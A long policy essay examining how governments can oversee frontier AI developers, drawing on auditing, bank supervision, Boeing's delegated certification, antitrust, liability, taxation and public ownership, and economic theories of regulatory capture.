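Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The results are unusually strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. But the trial tested the changes as a package,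 so it does not show how much each one contributed.

A central fund for auditors could work for AI, and Illinois could finance one with a levy on developers. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model and developers would worry about sharing secrets with all of them. Repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy, because two experts can study the same model and disagree about whether it is hiding something, whereas an engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again. A second team could still check simpler matters, such as whether an auditor had read the incident logs or reported a known break-in.

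### Bank examiners in New York

Resident examiners avoid some of these problems because the bank doesn't hire them, but they can still become too close to the people they examine. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews, described staff who were reluctant to challenge either the banks or their own superiors. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

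Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing her performance. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists broadcast parts of them in 2014, after a judge had dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings captured supervisors hesitating to confront Goldman, but one examiner's dispute cannot show how common such hesitation was.

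Staff at the New York Fed identified risks in JPMorgan Chase's investment office as early as 2008, and colleagues later recommended a full examination. In 2012 the office lost about $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had never carried out the recommended examination. Examiners had been inside the bank the whole time, but their access did not help much because nobody made the examination a priority.

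*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, provides more favourable evidence. It compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size elsewhere. The closely watched banks held less risky loans, had steadier earnings and grew just as fast. The economists worked at the New York Fed, but their comparison covers many banks over many years, so it deserves more weight than a few well-known failures.

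METR's staff face some of the same pressures as examiners, since they work alongside people whose goodwill they need. The pressure is greater in one way, because Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot end its supervision. Their freedom to publish offers some protection. METR openly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while working inside the company, whereas Segarra's disagreement with her superiors might never have become public without her recordings.

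### Delegated certification at Boeing

Before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, Boeing did much of its regulator's checking itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of approved manufacturers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything and manufacturers know their designs best. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

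The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not understand the change.

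Delegation was one of several causes, including the design itself and Boeing's decision not to describe MCAS in pilots' manuals. But the House transportation committee's final report (2020) shows how information failed to reach the regulator. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay Boeing considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported potential undue pressure.

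An AI developer's safety testers are in a similar position, since their pay and promotion depend on the company whose product they judge. Under most AI laws, they have even less backing than Boeing's engineers had, because they report to their employer and don't act for a regulator. Officials would also have trouble checking the testers' work, because an agency that has to rely on a developer's experts to explain a model may not know which questions to ask.

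The comparison does not rule out delegation. American manufacturers certified aircraft this way for decades while flying became much safer, helped by detailed engineering standards and public investigations of crashes. AI companies have few comparable standards, so a regulator that delegates checks to them has less to measure their work against. Congress kept the aviation system after the 737 MAX crashes, but a 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and forbade manufacturers to interfere with their work. By contrast, Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends to examine the company.

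## Competition law, liability, taxation and public ownership

Governments can also influence AI companies without examining their models. They can limit a company's size, make it pay for the harm it causes, tax its profits or own part of it. These tools are much older than AI, and most of them work slowly.

### Mergers, separation and access

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete and dominant companies from unfairly shutting rivals out. It also lets officials challenge mergers that would substantially reduce competition. It does not forbid a company from growing large by making better products, so a developer that gained a monopoly because its AI kept improving its own successors might not have broken competition law.

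The case for merger control is that keeping two companies apart is much easier than splitting them up later. But a company that can copy its AI workers has less need to buy other firms, so merger control would affect less of its growth. Developers can also absorb a rival without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger and cleared it, but decided in 2025 that Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review.

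Structural separation bars a company from owning businesses at different stages of an industry. A government could use it to put chip design, cloud computing and model development in separate companies. Google does all three and sells computing power to Anthropic, a rival. When chips are scarce, a company in Google's position could serve its own researchers first. This is a bigger concern when capability compounds, because a rival that loses six months of experiments may fall further behind with each new model. However, separation would not address a developer that rents all its computing power and uses its own models to build their successors. It would also lose the savings from designing chips and models together.

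Private lawsuits have had little success here. A group of ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim, though Microsoft failed to move the dispute into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

A utility-style access duty would require an AI developer to serve all customers on fair and equal terms, as an electricity network must. This would help companies that rely on a developer's models and fear that it will compete with them using a better model than it sells them. The faster models improve, the more valuable it is for the developer to have a better model than its customers. To remove this advantage, the duty would have to cover models the developer uses only internally, including any it had withheld as unsafe. Lawmakers would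 therefore need a safety exception, which developers could use as an excuse to refuse rivals.

Antitrust cases can take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. If a company's AI doubled in productivity every year, it would be about 30 times as productive by the end of a case that long.

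### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition law can also discourage companies from taking precautions together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

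Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They said the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country and are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

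*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint relies on the executives' own words, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with those two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier. In the plaintiffs' view, this proves intent.

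Those alleging collusion still have to prove an agreement, and executives who each praise a public proposal may be acting independently. They will also have trouble showing harm, because talks about safety are not evidence that anyone delayed a product, and the leading developers kept overtaking one another with new models that autumn.

An agreement among AI companies to delay a release might violate antitrust law even if the motive were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One expert cited this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects antitrust specialists' views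 on whether AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance from the agencies instead, such as a letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that keep rivals out.

Officials were more hostile. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of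 the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao (2026)) called the request a ruse. But the idea had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted one when the subscribers sued.

Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to agree on. They can probably share news of a jailbreak or develop common tests without one. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. A promise by rivals to postpone their models is far riskier, and on this point Amodei's caution looks better founded than Altman's confidence. The agencies could soon reduce the uncertainty. They are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration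 between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

When AI capability compounds, a developer that slows down alone may never catch up, which strengthens the case for coordination. Compounding also makes a badly designed agreement more dangerous. If the participating companies limited their public releases but kept using stronger models internally, they would move further ahead of everyone who had not joined. A law that set the same limits for every developer, including limits on internal use, would avoid both problems without requiring an agreement between companies.

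### Liability when a company cannot pay

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. A regulator does not need to know which precautions work, because the company has to work that out. But a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for will tend to take too little care, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

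Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $500 million would halve the chance to 1 percent. The precaution is worth buying, because it prevents an average of $1 billion in damage. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of just $100 million, and it will take the risk instead.

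Under strict liability, the developer would need at least $50 billion in assets before the precaution was worth its cost. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took the precaution would owe no damages, so $25 billion in assets would be enough. Negligence therefore gives a poorly funded company a better incentive, provided that a court can later work out which precautions were reasonable, which would be difficult with a technology that changes every few months.

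As a company grows more capable, it may become rich enough to pay for more of the harm it could do. A developer worth $1.5 trillion, the press estimate for Anthropic at its listing, would have ample reason to pay for the precaution in the example. But its models may also become capable of more harm. If the possible damage rose to $10 trillion, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to the public and at most $15 billion to the company. Even $15 billion is a generous estimate, because much of a company's market value consists of hoped-for profits that a disaster would wipe out.

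Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion would charge about $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, before adding its own costs. The developer would then spend $500 million to save $1 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer took the precaution. Otherwise careful and careless developers pay the same premium, and insurance may make them less careful.

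Insurers also have limited money. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, but these two sources together cover only about $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability to roughly that sum. For AI disasters too large to insure, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case. The damages would reflect the disaster the developer had risked, and the company would still exist to pay them. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which leaves a lot of room for error.

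### Consumer protection law

Regulators are already using older laws against AI developers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

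Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they say the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

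These cases show that governments can act without an AI statute, and the demands for documents may uncover facts that voluntary testing would miss. But a deception claim depends on what a company told its customers, so a developer can reduce its risk of such a claim by promising less about safety. A model that a developer uses only for its own research has no customers, so there is no one to bring it under this kind of claim. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

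### Windfall clauses and taxes

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They reasoned that the promise costs little while such profits remain unlikely, so companies might accept terms that they would refuse later.

Suppose a developer promises to give away 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of the world's yearly output. That output is about $120 trillion, so the company would pay nothing until it earned $1.2 trillion in a year, several times more than any company has earned so far. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would give away $160 billion. The promise would have to bind new owners and managers, and somebody outside the company would need the right to enforce it. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their own shares to charity, but that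 pledge does not commit the company's profits.

Governments can impose a similar charge without anyone's consent. The United States taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. A tax on returns well above the normal level should discourage less investment than a general tax on business, because projects earning normal returns would owe nothing extra. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei named tax policy as one of five areas that governments need to rethink because of AI.

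Compounding capability is a problem for both tools because a company can grow more powerful for years without reporting much profit. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and such spending reduces a developer's profit now or later. A tax on computing power would apply to such a company while it was still growing, and would slow its growth. But it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous research, and developers could respond by building data centres abroad.

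### Public shareholdings and nationalisation

Shares avoid this difficulty because they gain value as a company's prospects improve, even if it reports no profit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 per person in the United States.

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly been talking with White House officials for more than a year about donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares. The shares would start a Public Wealth Fund to pass on some of the returns from AI to citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 percent as well, according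 to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). None of these reports describes a completed transfer.

Some governments already own small stakes in AI developers. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's funding round in September 2025, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic the same month. The United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but received no board seat. A Chinese state-backed entity bought only 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 but gained one of its three board seats. A small stake can therefore bring more control than a larger one, depending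 on its terms.

The best argument for nationalisation, which would give the government full ownership, is that private investors should not control a technology that could cause a catastrophe or give its owner enormous power. A state owner could stop a project without worrying about losing sales to a rival. But whoever ran the government would hold the same power. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for property the state takes, so Anthropic alone might cost $1.5 trillion, and the price would rise as its AI became more capable. Staff might also resign, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023.

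### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when its regulators restrain that company. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety order cut the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by 10 percent, a public fund with 5 percent of the shares would lose $7.5 billion. Officials might also be tempted to treat competitors more harshly to raise the value of the government's shares.

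A similar conflict already exists for chips. The Commerce Department negotiated the Intel stake, and it also decides which advanced chips companies may export. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. This gave the government a financial reason to approve exports it had restricted on national security grounds.

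A separate fund with no voting rights could hold the shares, and the law could forbid its managers to contact the regulators. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman suggested, would remove the government's reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to regulate the whole group leniently and protect it from new competitors. If the fund paid dividends to every citizen, voters might share that interest.

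The United States has already dealt with a conflict of this kind in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

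## What regulatory capture is and when it pays

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. The outcome may be a statute, a rule, a failure to enforce a rule, or an underfunded agency. A policy failure with no corporate involvement is not capture, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and neither is corporate influence that leaves the public no worse off.

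Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed hard enough to explain an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the industry had a motive to seek the change does not prove that it caused the change.

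Some well-known evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only, and that it would take the railways' side more as it aged. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission went on to do.

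### Persuasion, error, ideology and bribery

| | Did the industry influence the decision? | Is the outcome against the public interest? | Is it capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | Yes, with sound evidence | No | No |
| Regulatory error | No | Yes | No |
| Shared ideology | Not necessarily | Perhaps | Only if companies deliberately spread the belief and the public loses by it |
| Bribery | Yes, if the official acts on the bribe | Usually | Yes, if the public loses by it |

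Ideology is the hardest of these to separate from capture. An official who already believes that markets correct themselves may side with companies in every case without being influenced by them. Bribery is easier to separate because it is only one of many methods of influence. Companies more often use lawful ones, such as campaign donations, job offers and friendly relations with officials. A single bribed inspector would also not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires a consistent or repeated shift in policy.

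### Why people disagree about what counts

Showing that a policy moved away from the public interest requires a view of what that interest is. Some people would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others by adding up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these measures, but they insist that anyone alleging capture state their view of the public interest in a form that others could disprove.

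In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging capture against the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for a bank regulator that ignores its own statute. It helps less with frontier AI, because Congress has passed no law on when a developer may release a model. A statute may also be a product of capture itself.

One lawsuit shows how difficult the judgement can be. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card (Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had located its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, although 25 states had supported Smiley.

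A regulator looks captured when, in the middle of a lawsuit, it writes a rule that benefits a company it supervises, but freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee limits might also make credit cheaper for everyone. Kwak thought many of the financial policies of those years could be defended the same way, so he did not call them capture outright.

People who expect AI to be dangerous tend to see weak rules as a sign of capture, while those who expect great benefits from it tend to see strict rules that way. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI use the term only for strict rules that keep newcomers out, although the academic meaning also covers rules that companies have weakened. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that accuse others of capture are sincere.

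### Rules that protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

Stigler argued that a powerful industry seeks rules rather than cash because a cash subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it, while a quota can keep the gains with the companies already there. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, even though the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board,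 which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

Voters seldom prevent regulatory capture, because each voter loses too little from it to make investigating worthwhile, while each company has a great deal at stake.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for lorries where railways made shorter journeys and so faced more competition from road transport. But when he tried to explain why states licensed some occupations earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. The smallest refineries received oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, against 3.8 percent for the largest, so political influence does not always follow company size.

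Carpenter and Moss object that Stigler inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so this method would find capture almost everywhere. The economist Sam Peltzman later gave a less absolute version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view that a rule can improve safety overall and still burden small companies more than large ones, as drug approval does.

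Companies seeking such rules often have allies who gain nothing from them financially. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal shops were closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. The theory helps explain how a law passes, but the advocates may still be right about the dangers of AI.

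### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Suppose a safety rule would bring the public a net benefit of $10 billion if an agency wrote it without pressure. If lobbying reduces that benefit to $6 billion, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $2 billion, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or start again.

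Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture by how much the public is harmed, not by how much influence the industry has. An agency that cared only about the industry would still be only weakly captured if its rules happened to do more good than harm. They suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is much rarer.

Companies can also use capture to remove regulation, by getting a rule weakened or persuading officials not to enforce it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think that most of the plausible American cases in recent decades were of this kind. One method is to have federal regulators override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators, including the Office of Thrift Supervision, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to lenders they supervised. Supporters of Stigler's theory often recommend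 deregulation as the cure for capture, but when the capture is corrosive, deregulation would give the companies what they wanted.

### Influence without payment

A company may be able to influence a regulator without offering anything in return. Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works because regulators favour people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Experiments suggest that group membership and status affect behaviour even when they are assigned arbitrarily. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted other trainees. In another study, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random.

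Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. One man there worked for the company's existing regulator. When an executive mistook him for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

An anecdote cannot show that this sense of belonging changed any decision. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that he could not isolate its effect, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes. Cultural influence counts as capture only if it turns policy against the public interest.

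Information capture works by controlling what policymakers know or by giving them too much material to process. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, examined the second method. American agencies must consider everything that companies and others submit on a proposed rule, but Congress and the courts have not required anyone to filter it, so companies have a reason to send too much. If an AI-enabled corporation submitted 50,000 pages of accurate technical comment, which its agents might write in a few days, one official reading a page every two minutes would need about 40 working weeks to read them.

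### A regulator that can keep quiet

The most a company will offer a regulator depends on what it stands to gain. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made this precise in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), first circulated as a working paper in 1988.

Their model has a Congress, an agency and a monopoly. Only the monopoly knows whether it is efficient. Congress must pay enough to keep an inefficient company in business, so an efficient one can pretend to be inefficient, collect the higher payment and keep the difference. Economists call this difference a rent, written here as R (Φ(ē) in the paper). The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the company is efficient, which it can hide but cannot forge. If it reports the proof, Congress cuts the payment and the company loses R, so the agency's silence is worth R to the company.

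The company could share some of that gain with the agency through a bribe, a future job, entertainment, or a promise not to criticise it in public. But some of the value is lost in the transfer, because a bribe can lead to prosecution and most people would rather have money than dinners of the same value. In the model, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the company 1 + λ_f dollars, where λ_f is the amount lost and is unrelated to the λ in the growth equation for AI research.

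The company will spend at most R, so the most valuable benefit it can offer is R/(1 + λ_f). Let s₁ be the agency's income if it reports the proof, and s₀ its income if it reports finding nothing. The agency stays honest if the reward for reporting is at least as large as the company's best offer:

s₁ − s₀ ≥ R/(1 + λ_f)

Congress has no reason to pay more than necessary, so it sets s₀ at s*, the lowest income the agency will accept, and pays s₁ = s* + R/(1 + λ_f) for the proof.

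The same reasoning applies to an agency that discovers a dangerous flaw in an AI model. R is then the profit the developer would lose if the agency reported the flaw and delayed the launch. Suppose R is $100 million and a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the developer $2. The developer can offer benefits worth up to $50 million to the agency, so the agency needs a reward of $50 million for reporting.

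Now suppose the developer grows and R rises tenfold, to $1 billion. The necessary reward also rises tenfold, to $500 million. If the actual reward stays at $50 million, the developer can match it by spending $100 million and come out $900 million ahead.

| Value of silence to the developer (R) | Cost to the developer of a $1 benefit | Reward that keeps the agency honest | Developer's gain from matching a $50 million reward |
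|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 | $50 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | $5 | $20 million | A loss of $150 million |
| $1 billion | $2 | $500 million | $900 million |
| $1 billion | $5 | $200 million | $750 million |

Stricter laws on bribery and later employment increase the loss in transfer. But if R is $1 billion, a $50 million reward would be enough only if each $1 of benefit cost the developer at least $20.

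R could plausibly grow this much. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July 2026. Two months' revenue at that rate is nearly $11 billion, although a delayed launch would put only part of that at risk. Public-sector pay does not rise with a company's revenue.

### What the result depends on

Civil servants normally earn the same salary whatever they report, so s₁ equals s₀. Taken literally, the model then implies that any company with something to hide could buy their silence. Most officials are more honest than that. Laffont and Tirole count an official's sense of public service as part of the loss in transfer, so its effect grows in proportion to the offer. If an official would instead refuse only offers below a fixed sum, a company whose R keeps growing will eventually be able to pay that sum. If an official would refuse every offer, R makes no difference.

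The tenfold result also assumes that the loss in transfer stays the same as the company grows. But journalists and prosecutors watch large companies more closely than start-ups, which could increase the loss on secret favours.

The number of people who hold the proof also matters. If ten officials each had it and could report it independently, the company would have to buy the silence of all ten. A reward of $50 million each would then be enough even at $1 billion.

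A secret bargain between a company and a regulator depends on trust, because no court will enforce it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a company may prefer the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates) to bribes. When the company openly hires regulators who were lenient, current regulators can see that it rewards leniency, which they could not learn from a hidden bribe.

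Two other assumptions fit AI less well. In the model, proof is clear once found, but the results of a test for deception may not be. An official could favour the company by interpreting the results generously, without hiding anything, and Congress would not know which interpretation to reward. The model also assumes that Congress wants only what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. Legislators who themselves depend on the industry might not offer the reward.

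### Making silence worth less

Laffont and Tirole show that Congress's best response to a growing R includes reducing R itself, so Congress does not have to keep raising rewards to match.

In their model, the rent exists because an efficient company can meet an inefficient company's cost target with less effort. Suppose that cutting unit costs by e takes e²/2 of effort from the managers, and that the efficient company starts with unit costs 2 lower. By pretending to be inefficient, it saves e²/2 − (e − 2)²/2, which equals 2e − 2. If the inefficient company's target is a cut of 6, the rent is 10. If Congress lowers the target to 4, the rent falls to 6, so the company has less reason to buy silence.

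The drawback is that a truly inefficient company now cuts its costs less, and its customers pay more. The threat of capture can therefore make regulation worse even if nobody accepts a favour, and investigators who look only for bribes would miss this harm.

Congress can also refuse to deal with inefficient companies. An efficient company then gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient, so the agency's silence is no use to it. Licensing has a similar effect on AI developers. If an AI model needs the agency's approval before release, hiding a bad test result does not get it onto the market. The developer would need a false favourable report, which the agency in the theoretical model cannot produce but a real agency might.

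Another version of the model resembles the story of the bootleggers and Baptists. A factory pollutes as it produces, and environmentalists want it to produce less. The company and the environmentalists can each gain if the agency hides proof of how efficient the factory is, but in different cases. Hiding proof that the factory is efficient protects the company's rent and leaves output unchanged. If the factory is inefficient, the company has no rent to protect, but hiding the proof leads Congress to order less output, which suits the environmentalists. To give them less reason to seek the agency's silence, Congress orders more output from an inefficient factory than it otherwise would when the agency reports nothing. Cutting costs then matters more, so Congress also sets a tougher cost target, which raises an efficient company's rent. Better-organised environmentalists therefore increase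 the company's rent, as long as closing the factory is not an option.

### Applying the definition

Suppose the leading AI developers lobby for a licence that costs $20 million per model, whatever the size of the developer. The fee is about 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents in this way, and that general laws on harm, contracts and fraud are usually enough.

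The incumbents' support alone does not show whether the licence is capture. In the earlier example of a 30-day review, licensing halved the total cost to the public if two models in 100 were dangerous, but raised it about sixfold if only one in 1,000 was. If the danger is common, the licence serves the public even if the companies lobbied for it out of greed. If the danger is rare and their lobbying produced the law, the licence is strong capture. If licensing is worthwhile but the companies blocked a cheaper, equally safe procedure for small developers, it is weak capture.

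Suppose a regulator proposes that people review every action an AI agent takes. A company submits trials that outsiders have repeated, showing that automated monitoring finds as many incidents at a tenth of the cost. The regulator relaxes the rule and the company saves a lot of money. This is honest persuasion, because the public gets the same protection for less money. Suppose instead that the company ran five trials and submitted only the favourable one. If the relaxed rule then lets more incidents through, the company has achieved corrosive capture by controlling information. The regulator might receive the same document in both cases, so it would need to ask whether the company had left out any trials.

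The hardest case is an agency that has no tests of its own and adopts the industry's. If developers created the tests in good faith and the tests miss a danger nobody had thought of, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because no company intended the result. Wei and colleagues put less weight on intent and treat the power to set default standards as a form of influence, so the same case might meet their definition. Both definitions apply if a developer promoted a test because it knew its models would pass it but fail a better one. To tell these cases apart, an agency has to find out what the developer knew and whether independent experts would have chosen the same test, and both are hard to do without experts of its own.

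## The evidence of capture in AI policy

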